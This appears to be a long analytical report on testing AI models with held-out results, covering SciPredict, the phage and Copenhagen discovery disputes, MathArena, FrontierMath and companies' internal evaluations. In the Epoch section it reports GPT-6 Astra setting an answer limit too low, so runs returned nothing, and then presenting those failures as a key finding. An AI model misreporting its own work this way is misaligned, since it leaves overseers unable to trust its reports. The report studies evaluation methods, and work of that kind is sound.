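Results in the natural sciences seem harder to predict, at least in the form tested by *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Specialists wrote 405 questions covering 33 subfields from papers published after March 2025. About 40% are multiple-choice, 32% ask for an answer in words and 28% ask for a number within a range set by the specialists. The 15 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, got between 14% and 26% right. Other specialists, answering questions in their own subfields, got about 20%.

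Multiple-choice questions had three or four options each, so someone who guessed on them and got everything else wrong would score 10% to 13% overall. The weakest models scored close to this, which suggests they had almost no ability to predict these results. The best models did only slightly better than the human experts.

The experts could tell which questions they could answer, as they were right about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable and about 5% of the time on those they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated a question. Vivalt may have found better results on uncertainty because the models were newer or because the task was different, since estimating a range for a small economic effect is not much like judging whether a chemistry experiment is predictable.

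The background supplied with a question also affects the score. When Sehwag and colleagues added background facts chosen by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 points on average. Notes that the models wrote for themselves often lowered it. An organiser who wants to compare rounds would have to keep the amount of background roughly constant, which is hard if each contributor writes their own summary.

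Writing and checking SciPredict's questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 expert hours, or about 18 hours per question. Researchers who describe their own unpublished study could probably do this work faster, because they already know the design and the result. SciPredict's questions also go out of date quickly, because they come from published papers that newer models may have read. According to Vivalt, the training data of Claude Opus 4.6 runs to August 2025, so that model may have read any SciPredict paper published before then.

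### Comparing published and unpublished studies

If a model predicts published results better than unpublished ones, the gap might show how much it gains from having the published results in its training data. For example, if it predicts 80% of published results correctly and 65% of unpublished ones, this contamination could explain all 15 points, but so could other differences between the two groups of studies.

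Researchers often leave null results (findings of no effect) unpublished, so a model that usually predicts an effect will do worse on unpublished studies even if it has read none of either kind. Topics also differ, because a result in a popular field may be published sooner and have more related work for the model to draw on. These differences can also hide contamination. In the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions correlated more strongly with the results of unpublished studies, although having read a result cannot plausibly make it harder to predict. The unpublished studies may have had effects that were easier to rank. The finding makes it unlikely that GPT-4's success was mostly recall, but it doesn't show that recall added nothing.

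The comparison of published and unpublished AI research ideas has a similar problem. The system scored 77% on published pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ones, but the unpublished ideas were all about ways of prompting language models, while the published ones ranged from robotics to computer vision. With only 33 unpublished pairs, chance could also explain the gap.

One way to correct for such differences is to give the same questions to an older model that finished training before any of the studies appeared. These figures are invented:

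| | Published studies | Unpublished studies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, trained after the first group came out | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Older model, trained before either group | 68% | 60% | 8 points |

The older model cannot have read any of the answers, so its 8-point gap must come from the studies themselves. That leaves 7 points as the estimated effect of contamination. The estimate assumes that the newer model's greater ability helps equally with both groups, which may not be true. People who haven't read the studies could be used instead of the older model, but the same caveat would apply.

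An organiser could run a more reliable test by choosing at random which results to release first, then testing a model trained before the rest were released. The two groups of results would differ only by chance. This would require enough authors who did not mind whether their preprint appeared this month or next year, and in practice few would accept such a delay for the sake of a test.

### Where unpublished studies already collect

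Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt launched the Social Science Prediction Platform in 2020. Social scientists post a description of a study and a short survey, and other people predict the results before they are known. In *Forecasting Social Science* (2025), DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 100 of these projects. According to Vivalt, research shows that human forecasts have predictive power but also systematic errors.

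Each project on the platform has a dated question, a set of human forecasts and, eventually, an answer. Running AI models on the same surveys would provide the human comparison that Vivalt's AI study lacks, at little extra cost. A forecaster pasting the survey into a chatbot would also matter less, because the survey contains the question but not the result.

Preregistrations are another source. The Open Science Framework, a widely used registry, lets researchers keep a registration under embargo for up to four years, so rivals can't read it. Nobody can change the record's date, so an organiser can confirm that the researchers chose their main outcomes before they saw the data. However, the embargo covers only the plan, and researchers may present the results at a conference before it ends.

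A study's plan can contain part of the answer. Five of the 39 plans that Vivalt examined for this contained results from pilot studies. One, for a study of discrimination in nursing-home admissions, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for three outcomes. Dropping the papers with pilot results raised Astra's error slightly, from 0.021 to 0.023. An organiser could also remove the pilot figures before the test.

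Many questions written from plans have to be discarded when the organiser relies on the published paper for answers. Vivalt's models wrote 14,103 questions from the plans, but only 1,459 (about 10%) entered the main sample. Most of the others were dropped because the paper did not report a matching result. Researchers who took part before publication could look up many of the missing numbers, including null results that would never have appeared in the paper.

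## Case reports: scientists who tested AI on their own unpublished findings

A scientist with one unpublished result can run a small test alone by asking an AI system the question that the result answers. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, did this with Google's AI co-scientist. Its answer matched his result, which made headlines in 2025. In 2026, a dispute began when Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that a discovery announced by Anthropic matched unpublished work his team had shared with the company's model, Claude. He had not been testing the model, but anyone who contributes unpublished work to a test could end up in a similar dispute.

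### Phage tails and the AI co-scientist

A typical phage has a protein shell around its DNA, called a capsid, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can enter. Some stretches of bacterial DNA spread from cell to cell by exploiting phages. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own capsids but has to get its tails from phages.

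These islands occur in several species of bacteria, which is puzzling because most phages infect only a narrow range of hosts. Through years of experiments, Penadés's group found that cf-PICIs can use the tails of many different phages, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. The finding matters for medicine because genes that move between bacteria can spread antibiotic resistance.

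Before publishing, the group put the question to the co-scientist, a set of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model and described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025). A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, others criticise the hypotheses, and a tournament ranks them against one another. Other agents then revise the hypotheses, and the cycle repeats. The agents can search the web throughout.

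The scientists asked the system how cf-PICIs come to exist across multiple bacterial species. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that they interact with the tails of diverse phages, which expands their host range. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* (2025) reported that the system took 48 hours to reach this answer, compared with about a decade for the scientists. That comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the decade included the experiments that proved the hypothesis, which the system did not have to do. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said it did not.

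The group wrote up the test with Google researchers in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025). The paper assesses the five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some opened new lines of research. Penadés told the BBC that all five made sense and that one had never occurred to his group.

The paper also compares the co-scientist with other language models. This comparison helps explain a match, provided that every model gets the same background papers and web access. If an ordinary model finds the mechanism from a single prompt, the answer was probably easy to assemble from public work. If only the co-scientist finds it, the long cycle of criticism and ranking probably helped. Neither result would show how far the answer was from the published literature, which became the main ground for objecting to the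 test.

### The 2023 paper

New Scientist reported in 2025 that Penadés's group had published a paper on the same islands two years earlier, and that the co-scientist's input included this paper. The paper's title stated that the islands steal phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the researchers thought an island could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés acknowledged that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credited the system with putting them together.

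| Part of the answer | Available to the system? |
|---|---|
| cf-PICIs occur in several bacterial species | Yes, the question said so |
| They make their own capsids and take tails from phages | Yes, in the 2023 paper |
| The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Yes, as general knowledge about phages |
| They use tails from diverse phages to reach new species | No |
| They can pick up these tails outside the cell | No |

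The test was therefore only partly held out. According to both papers, the new finding was not public when the researchers asked the question, so the system could not have copied it. But this is a strong case of nearby-answer leakage, because anyone who knew the first three rows was one short step from the fourth. That step was not trivial, since the specialists who wrote the 2023 paper had not taken it. New Scientist suggested that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed limitation that had held the humans back.

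The result is good evidence that an AI system in early 2025 could combine published findings into a hypothesis worth testing, but weak evidence that it could have worked out the mechanism without the 2023 paper. The group could have measured how much that paper helped by running the system with and without it, or by giving the same material to phage specialists who did not know the result.

The grading also left room for generosity. Both papers summarize the match as the use of diverse phage tails, which covers the fourth row of the table but not the fifth. That could count as the whole finding or half of it, depending on how the answer is worded. The people who judged the match had an interest in it, because Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa co-wrote Google's paper. An independent specialist using a grading rule written in advance would have been more convincing.

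### How much one match can count for

A match is stronger evidence that a system can work out unknown mechanisms when a system that only recombines what it has read would be unlikely to produce it. Suppose we think the two kinds of system are equally likely, and the first kind would find the phage answer 60% of the time. If no published paper came close, the second kind would find it 10% of the time, and a match would raise our confidence that the system is the first kind from 50% to 86%. With access to the 2023 paper, the second kind might find it 50% of the time, and a match would raise our confidence only to 55%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the distance to the nearest paper matters more than how impressive the finding is.

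Publicity makes single cases harder to interpret, because readers need to know how many people tried, not just who succeeded. If 20 laboratories each asked an AI system about an unpublished result, and each had a 10% chance of a lucky match, the chance of at least one match would be 88%. A laboratory with a match could take it to the newspapers, while those without one would probably say nothing.

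A single success, even a clean one, is weak evidence of how often a system succeeds. One success in one attempt gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success rate. One such result can refute the claim that AI systems never do a certain thing, but it can't rank two systems or show whether next year's model is better. A programme that tracks the strongest models would need many such cases, chosen before anyone knew how the AI would perform on them.

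### The Copenhagen dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

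One of the 20 was a system that Anthropic named ART, found in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The row resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The function of ART is still unknown, and nobody has shown that it can edit genes.

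Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. The team had published none of this, but had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with them. Mestre told the newspaper that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models".

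In October he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" as his own. Recul recounts that he had kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

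Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the first statement does not address his concern. The other two do, but outsiders cannot check them. Mestre has decided to stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

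### Four explanations for the same match

| Explanation | Evidence so far | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude found the repeats independently in the DNA | Records of the agents' work | A repeat of the search with an older model |
| Claude learned of them from the team's chats during training | The team shared unpublished work; Anthropic denies training on chats | An outside audit of the training data |
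| Anthropic's biologists saw the chats | None; Anthropic denies that they had access | Access logs for the account |
| Human experts steered the search towards a system they already knew about | Other specialists knew of such systems | The full prompt, and notes on how people chose among the 20 reports |

Independent discovery is quite plausible, because the repeats are visible in the DNA and both groups were studying the same class of enzyme. In Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues state that session transcripts show Claude recognising the unusual repeats by examining the DNA directly. They link this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA.

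The transcripts are useful evidence, but they only cover the search itself. Training could have made the model more inclined to notice jumbo-phage enzymes without leaving any trace in the transcripts. This would have mattered most when the agents cut 3,500 candidates to 20, because a slight preference at that stage could decide whether ART got a report. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the transcripts can't rule it out.

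Humans may also have directed the work to some degree. Bot Mutiny notes that, according to the technical report, the first phase ran without human intervention and ended with reports to human reviewers, after which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". Anthropic's biologists could therefore have heard of the systems without seeing anyone's chats.

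Anthropic could test the training explanation by repeating the search with a model that finished every stage of training before Mestre's team first mentioned the repeats to Claude. If the older model also picked out ART, the chats would not be needed to explain the find. If it didn't, that might only mean the older model is less capable. Anthropic would need to run the search more than once, because the agents may choose different candidates each time.

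### What to write down before a test

The Copenhagen dispute shows that independent discovery and a leak can produce the same answer and be hard to tell apart afterwards. Mestre's evidence is in private files, and Anthropic's is in its own systems. A dated record made beforehand would have narrowed the disagreement considerably.

Authors can show that a finding existed by a certain date without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. In practice, nobody can recover the file from the hash, and changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. When the authors later release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed on the earlier date. If the answer is short, they should add some random text before hashing it, because otherwise a rival could hash every likely answer and look for a match.

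A hash of Mestre's dissertation draft would have shown what his team knew and when. It would not have shown how anyone else came to know it, so the record for a test item also needs to cover:

- The nearest published work, set against each part of the answer as in the phage table above.
- The grading rule. They state which parts an answer must contain to count as a match, and who will decide.
- Everyone who has had the result, including AI systems. The entry for each AI chat needs to say roughly what the authors disclosed as well as when, because "used Claude for editing" would not show whether the repeats themselves were in the text.
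- The test itself. The organiser keeps the exact model version, the full prompt, every file supplied and the complete output, including hypotheses that did not match.
- The developer's own research. If the company has scientists working on the same subject, they file a hash of their notes and results before they receive the item.

The last entry protects the developer as well as the contributor. Suppose a laboratory lends its unpublished enzyme result to a test in March, and the developer announces the same result in June. If the developer had filed a hash of its draft in February, it could release the draft to show that it had the result first. Without the hash, it would have to ask the laboratory to take its word, as Anthropic is now asking Mestre to do.

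## The alternatives: new preprints, commissioned private questions and open problems

Dated records, hashes and agreements with every author are a lot of work for one test question, and are worth it only if easier sources of questions are not good enough. An organiser could instead use newly public papers, pay experts to write private questions, or set unsolved problems.

### Turning new papers into questions

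Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, show how software can do most of the work with new papers. They illustrate their method on 4,000 mathematics papers that appeared on arXiv between May and September 2022:

1. The program downloads the authors' source files, which were usable for 3,922 papers.
2. It extracts every theorem, 14,747 in all.
3. A language model keeps the theorems that have a single exact answer, such as a number or a formula. Only 407 passed.
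4. The model rewrites each theorem as a question and answer, which worked for 401. For example, a theorem stating that there are *n*²/4 + 1 permutations of a certain kind becomes a question about how many there are.
5. The model discards questions with answers that are obvious or easy to guess, which left 280.

The model being tested receives the question and everything in the paper before the theorem. The researchers obtained 633 questions from about 9,000 papers and expect more than 70 new ones a month. OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested, got 49.1% right.

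Zhang and colleagues also compared papers from before and after the training cutoffs of three older models. All else being equal, recall should have helped with the older papers, but the models did better on the newer ones. The researchers suggest that the models had trained on a lot of recent mathematics and so knew the topics better.

*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, describes ArXivRoll, which takes a passage from a new paper and shuffles the sentences, removes some of them, or cuts the passage short. The model then has to choose the right order, the missing sentences or the continuation. This method doesn't need theorems, so it works in eight fields, from biology to economics. The researchers plan to create a new set of questions every six months, use it once and then publish it.

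They also try to measure how much public tests overestimate a model. For one public and one private test in the same field, their measure is

overestimation = 2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score)

It ranged from 0.48 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.41 for Qwen2.5 72B. These figures are weak evidence of contamination because the two tests pose different tasks. A model that scores 80% on a public exam and 30% on reordering sentences gets 0.91 even if it has never seen either test. The researchers also limited answers to 50 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B scored about 20% on the reordering task, below both a much smaller model from the same family and the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may have failed to answer in the required form.

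### MathArena's monthly tests

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, the most current system of this kind. Its ArXivMath test has had a new edition almost every month since December 2025. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects about 95% of the papers. It tries to write one question from each remaining paper, preferably about an open problem or conjecture that the paper settles. Another automated check looks for questions that are ambiguous or give away their own answer, and then a person reviews the remaining questions.

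Each edition requires about $100 of model use and one day of human review. The August edition had 57 questions, which works out to less than $2 and roughly eight minutes of review per question. Running the models on the questions costs extra, and the team skipped July because it lacked the money to create and run that edition.

Two other tests use the same supply of papers. BrokenArXiv asks models to prove claims that new papers have refuted, to see whether they notice. ArXivLean asks for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. These are the percentage scores of four models:

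| Model | ArXivMath, August | September | October | ArXivLean, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 | 17.0 |

The ArXivMath scores are high even after the team made the test harder in August. BrokenArXiv leaves more room for improvement. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 80% and 86%, and no open-weight model scored above the 66.7% that a model would get by always declining to answer.

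### Asking what will happen to a paper

Test questions can also ask about events that follow a paper's publication. In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a frozen collection of older papers and no internet access, then asked which of four newer papers would be cited most or what award a paper would win. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in their main comparison, was right 55.8% of the time.

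For awards, they also tested papers from before the cutoff. They argue that the comparison shows why later papers make a better test, but 7 of the 11 models did better on the later papers, and recall would produce the opposite result. The two groups of papers probably differed in other ways. Citations and awards also measure how other researchers received a paper, not whether its findings are right.

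### How long a new paper stays usable

A model with web access can look up the paper that a question came from. MathArena therefore gives models software for calculations but no internet connection. This means it can't test how well they use the literature, which is a large part of research. Private questions don't have this problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that models may search the web during its mathematics test because the problems are not public.

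New papers also stop being usable as tests once models are trained on them. According to Epoch AI's web page for FrontierMath Erdős, the latest published cutoff among the models Epoch had tested on that benchmark by 29 October 2026 was in June, so an examiner could use papers from July to October. None of those papers would be usable for a model with a cutoff in late October. MathArena retires each edition after three months, which is sensible now but would be too slow if developers began training their models on new papers every month.

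Developers can also train models on this kind of question. Dekoninck and colleagues used their software to create almost 6,000 questions from older papers, then trained a small model on those questions. The model's score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and 10.6 points on a simplified BrokenArXiv. No answers had leaked, so checking dates would not reveal this kind of advantage.

Testing models on a paper after it is submitted to arXiv but before it is announced might prevent them from getting the answers through web search or retraining. arXiv usually announces a paper between a few hours and a few days after submission, or later if a moderator has questions. Until then, the paper is finished and dated, but the public can't read it. If the authors agreed, arXiv could pass the paper to an evaluator, who would write a question and collect the models' answers before the announcement. Grading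 could wait until afterwards. RealMath, ArXivRoll and MathArena all start from papers that are already public.

A few days is enough for short questions, since MathArena's review takes one day, but too short for harder tasks, since FrontierMath Erdős allows a model 72 hours per problem. arXiv could solve this by letting authors choose a two-week delay, much as the Protein Data Bank lets them mark a structure as a CASP target. The evaluator would still need to ask the authors about earlier disclosures.

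### FrontierMath: private questions made to order

Epoch AI created FrontierMath by commissioning original problems from mathematicians, who reportedly received $300 to $1,000 for each. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see all the problems, and the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

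The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not publicly name OpenAI as the funder until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for o3. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was accurate but said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

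OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to a reply from Epoch AI in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. If it tries several versions of a model on the problems and releases the one that scores best, the published score will be somewhat too high. The holdout set makes this harder but does not prevent it, because a company that has the problems could have its own mathematicians solve them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did either, but outsiders cannot check.

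Keeping questions secret also means that few people can spot mistakes in them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. The benchmark was a year and a half old by then. Every model scored higher after the corrections, though the rankings stayed similar.

The problems are also becoming too easy. FrontierMath has four difficulty tiers, and GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems it attempted in the original version of the hardest tier. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even if nobody leaks the remaining problems, they are no longer very useful for comparing the strongest models.

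### Problems that nobody has solved

The answer to an open problem can't leak because nobody has found it yet. Epoch AI has used this idea in two benchmarks. In one of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, a model has to find an object with certain properties, and a program called a verifier checks it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI also sells access to the verifiers, and OpenAI was the only buyer at the launch in July 2026.

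FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean instead, so a model can prove or disprove each statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. In September, Adamczewski and Bloom reported results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

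There are several possible reasons for a failure, and the score doesn't separate them:

- The model may not have found the key idea.
- It may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an AI-generated proof of another Erdős problem. The proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep known result from scratch.
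- It may have run out of money. In additional attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems, one of them at a cost of $617.
- The statement may be impossible to prove or disprove in Lean's system.

First Proof's referees, by contrast, knew that every problem had a proof and could see where an AI system's argument went wrong.

Scores this low also make it hard to compare models. A model that could solve 3% of such problems would score zero on a set of 68 about one time in eight. Astra solved the same two problems in every attempt, so its successes were not luck. But the four scores of zero don't show whether those models are equally far from solving any of the problems.

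Open problems can also be used up quickly. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Within two months, the 3% score had therefore become a poor guide to what the strongest AI could do. Adamczewski and Bloom propose dropping the problems solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. This prevents contamination, but the remaining problems are presumably harder, so a better model could score lower than Astra did on the full set.

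### The four sources compared

The figures for volunteered results come from First Proof and CASP.

| | New public papers | Commissioned private questions | Open problems | Results volunteered by authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | Under $2 and about eight minutes of review (ArXivMath) | Reportedly $300 to $1,000 for the author, plus checking | Little to write; up to $300 per attempt (FrontierMath Erdős) | The result is free; grading one AI proof takes about 1.5 expert days |
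| Volume | About 50 a month in mathematics | 350 in the original FrontierMath | 68, with 51 unsolved after two months | 10 per First Proof round, about 90 per CASP round |
| Leakage risk | High with web access or newer training data | Low, except to a funder that can see them | None until someone publishes a solution | Low if the authors have kept the result to themselves |
| Realism | Real results, but only those with short answers | Invented for the test | Very high | High, and open to almost any kind of task |
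| Ease of grading | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic with Lean | Automatic for numbers and structures, slow for proofs |
| Life of an item | About three months | Years, unless models outgrow it | Until someone solves it | Usually one round |

Volunteered results are the most flexible source, but those that need expert graders cost the most per item. The main question is therefore whether new public papers, which cost much less, are good enough.

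### The case for public papers, and its limits

Dekoninck and colleagues have good evidence for their approach. Across 28 models, scores on ArXivMath had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier, which human experts wrote and kept private. The models also did about equally well on editions from before and after their release, so there is little sign of contamination. Because MathArena publishes its questions and the models' answers, outsiders can find mistakes, whereas many of FrontierMath's errors lasted a year and a half. One reviewer can prepare a new edition in a day, without a meeting of referees like First Proof's.

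This is probably good enough for a monthly ranking of models on short mathematical answers, so asking mathematicians to hold back their results for one would waste their time. There is weaker evidence that it is good enough for other purposes.

A high correlation across 28 models mainly shows that both tests separate strong models from weak ones, not that they rank the best models correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on ArXivMath in August and behind it in September and October. The comparison of editions is also less reassuring than it seems, because papers that appeared between a model's cutoff and its release are as new to the model as later ones. Its scores should therefore be consistent whether or not it benefits from papers it has read.

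ArXivMath and FrontierMath both require final answers, so their results may agree partly because they test the same skill. When MathArena required Lean proofs instead, GPT-6.1 Sol fell from first place to third among the models in the table above. Questions with short answers also cover only a small part of mathematics. RealMath obtained about 7 questions per 100 papers, and more than 40% of those questions came from number theory and combinatorics.

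Outside mathematics, public papers yield fewer usable questions. BioStudyBench's strict filter let only about 1% of biomedical papers become tasks. Papers also leave out most of the failed experiments needed to write troubleshooting questions. An AI agent that searches the literature as it works, as a scientist would, can't be tested fairly on a public paper, because it could find the answer there. Unpublished results are most likely to be worth their cost for testing such agents, and for questions about long proofs and laboratory problems.

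## Companies' internal results as test material

AI companies produce material that public papers leave out, such as failed experiments and practical problems that took days to solve. Suppose a training run slows down after a code change, and two engineers need three days to find the cause. To make a test question, the company gives a model the code and logs from the day the fault appeared and asks what went wrong. Because the problem is real and the engineers' fix supplies the answer, nobody has to pay an expert to invent a problem. This one is also recent, and the company will probably never publish it.

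A model that can reliably find faults like this one can help build its successor. Companies and governments would like to know early when a model can do this, but ordinary benchmarks give only weak evidence of it.

### Fixed tests made from past problems

OpenAI published a system card, a document on tests and risks, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The card describes a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which has 20 of the company's own research and engineering problems. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and the records of the affected run, and has to diagnose the fault.

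Twenty problems are too few to detect small improvements. A model that solves four of them scores 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 42%. OpenAI could add more, but its major projects presumably don't run into that much trouble often enough to supply hundreds.

OpenAI's system cards also include TroubleshootingBench, a biology test based on unpublished laboratory knowledge. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, with three troubleshooting questions on each. Anyone who started from a published protocol had to change several steps, which reduces the risk that a model can draw on similar published answers but doesn't remove it. Twelve other specialists took the test as a human baseline, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. A model can therefore beat most of these specialists while getting most of the questions wrong. The test items are closer to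 commissioned questions than to company records, because the scientists wrote them for the test.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's own AI research tests and a staff survey. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found in its original review (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

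For its August report, Anthropic tested how well models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives the scores as 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Without the questions, an outsider can't tell whether 62.8% means that Model 2 could do most of a researcher's job or only the easier parts of it.

### Tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to agents

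OpenAI also measures how agents do on everyday work, and describes its method in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026. Researchers give tasks to coding agents during their normal work, and an AI classifier later judges whether the agent succeeded, when it can tell how the task ended. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed.

In November the company published new figures in a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

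| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

Nobody wrote these tasks as test questions, and new ones arrive every day, so they are in that respect an ideal source of test material. But staff choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures do not measure changes in ability alone.

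Suppose the agents do not improve, and always succeed on 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of coding jobs. In March, staff give them one monitoring job for every four coding jobs. By October, the staff have learned what the agents are good at and give them three monitoring jobs for every two coding jobs.

March: 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 35.8%

October: 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 25% = 57.4%

In this example, the success rate rises by almost 22 points with no change in the agents' ability. That is close to the 23-point rise that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours. The mix of tasks here is invented, and the real mix may have shifted toward harder tasks instead. In September OpenAI reported that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If the October tasks were harder than the March ones, even within the same time band, the agents improved by more than the table suggests.

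The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could skew its success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and agents complete 35 of the other 70, the measured success rate is 50%, but the true rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the size of this problem may have changed.

A company could avoid the selection problem by saving a random sample of tasks from March and giving them to the October model. But by then the company's code would contain the solutions, and the newer model might have trained on that code. Running the March model on October's tasks would be safer, because its training ended before anyone solved them.

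### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI describes a simpler approach in *How close is AI to taking my job*, which is to choose tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and check again as models improve. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried this on his own job, and the AI failed every task.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger version in October. Six models did work in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch scored each result against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

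Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failed task, because Epoch would reject or send back the same work from a person. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An automatic check for a complete experiment and a written conclusion might have passed this report, but someone who does the job could see what went wrong.

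In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that another six models also failed to meet the employee standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can therefore lead on standard tests and still fall short at a research group's everyday work.

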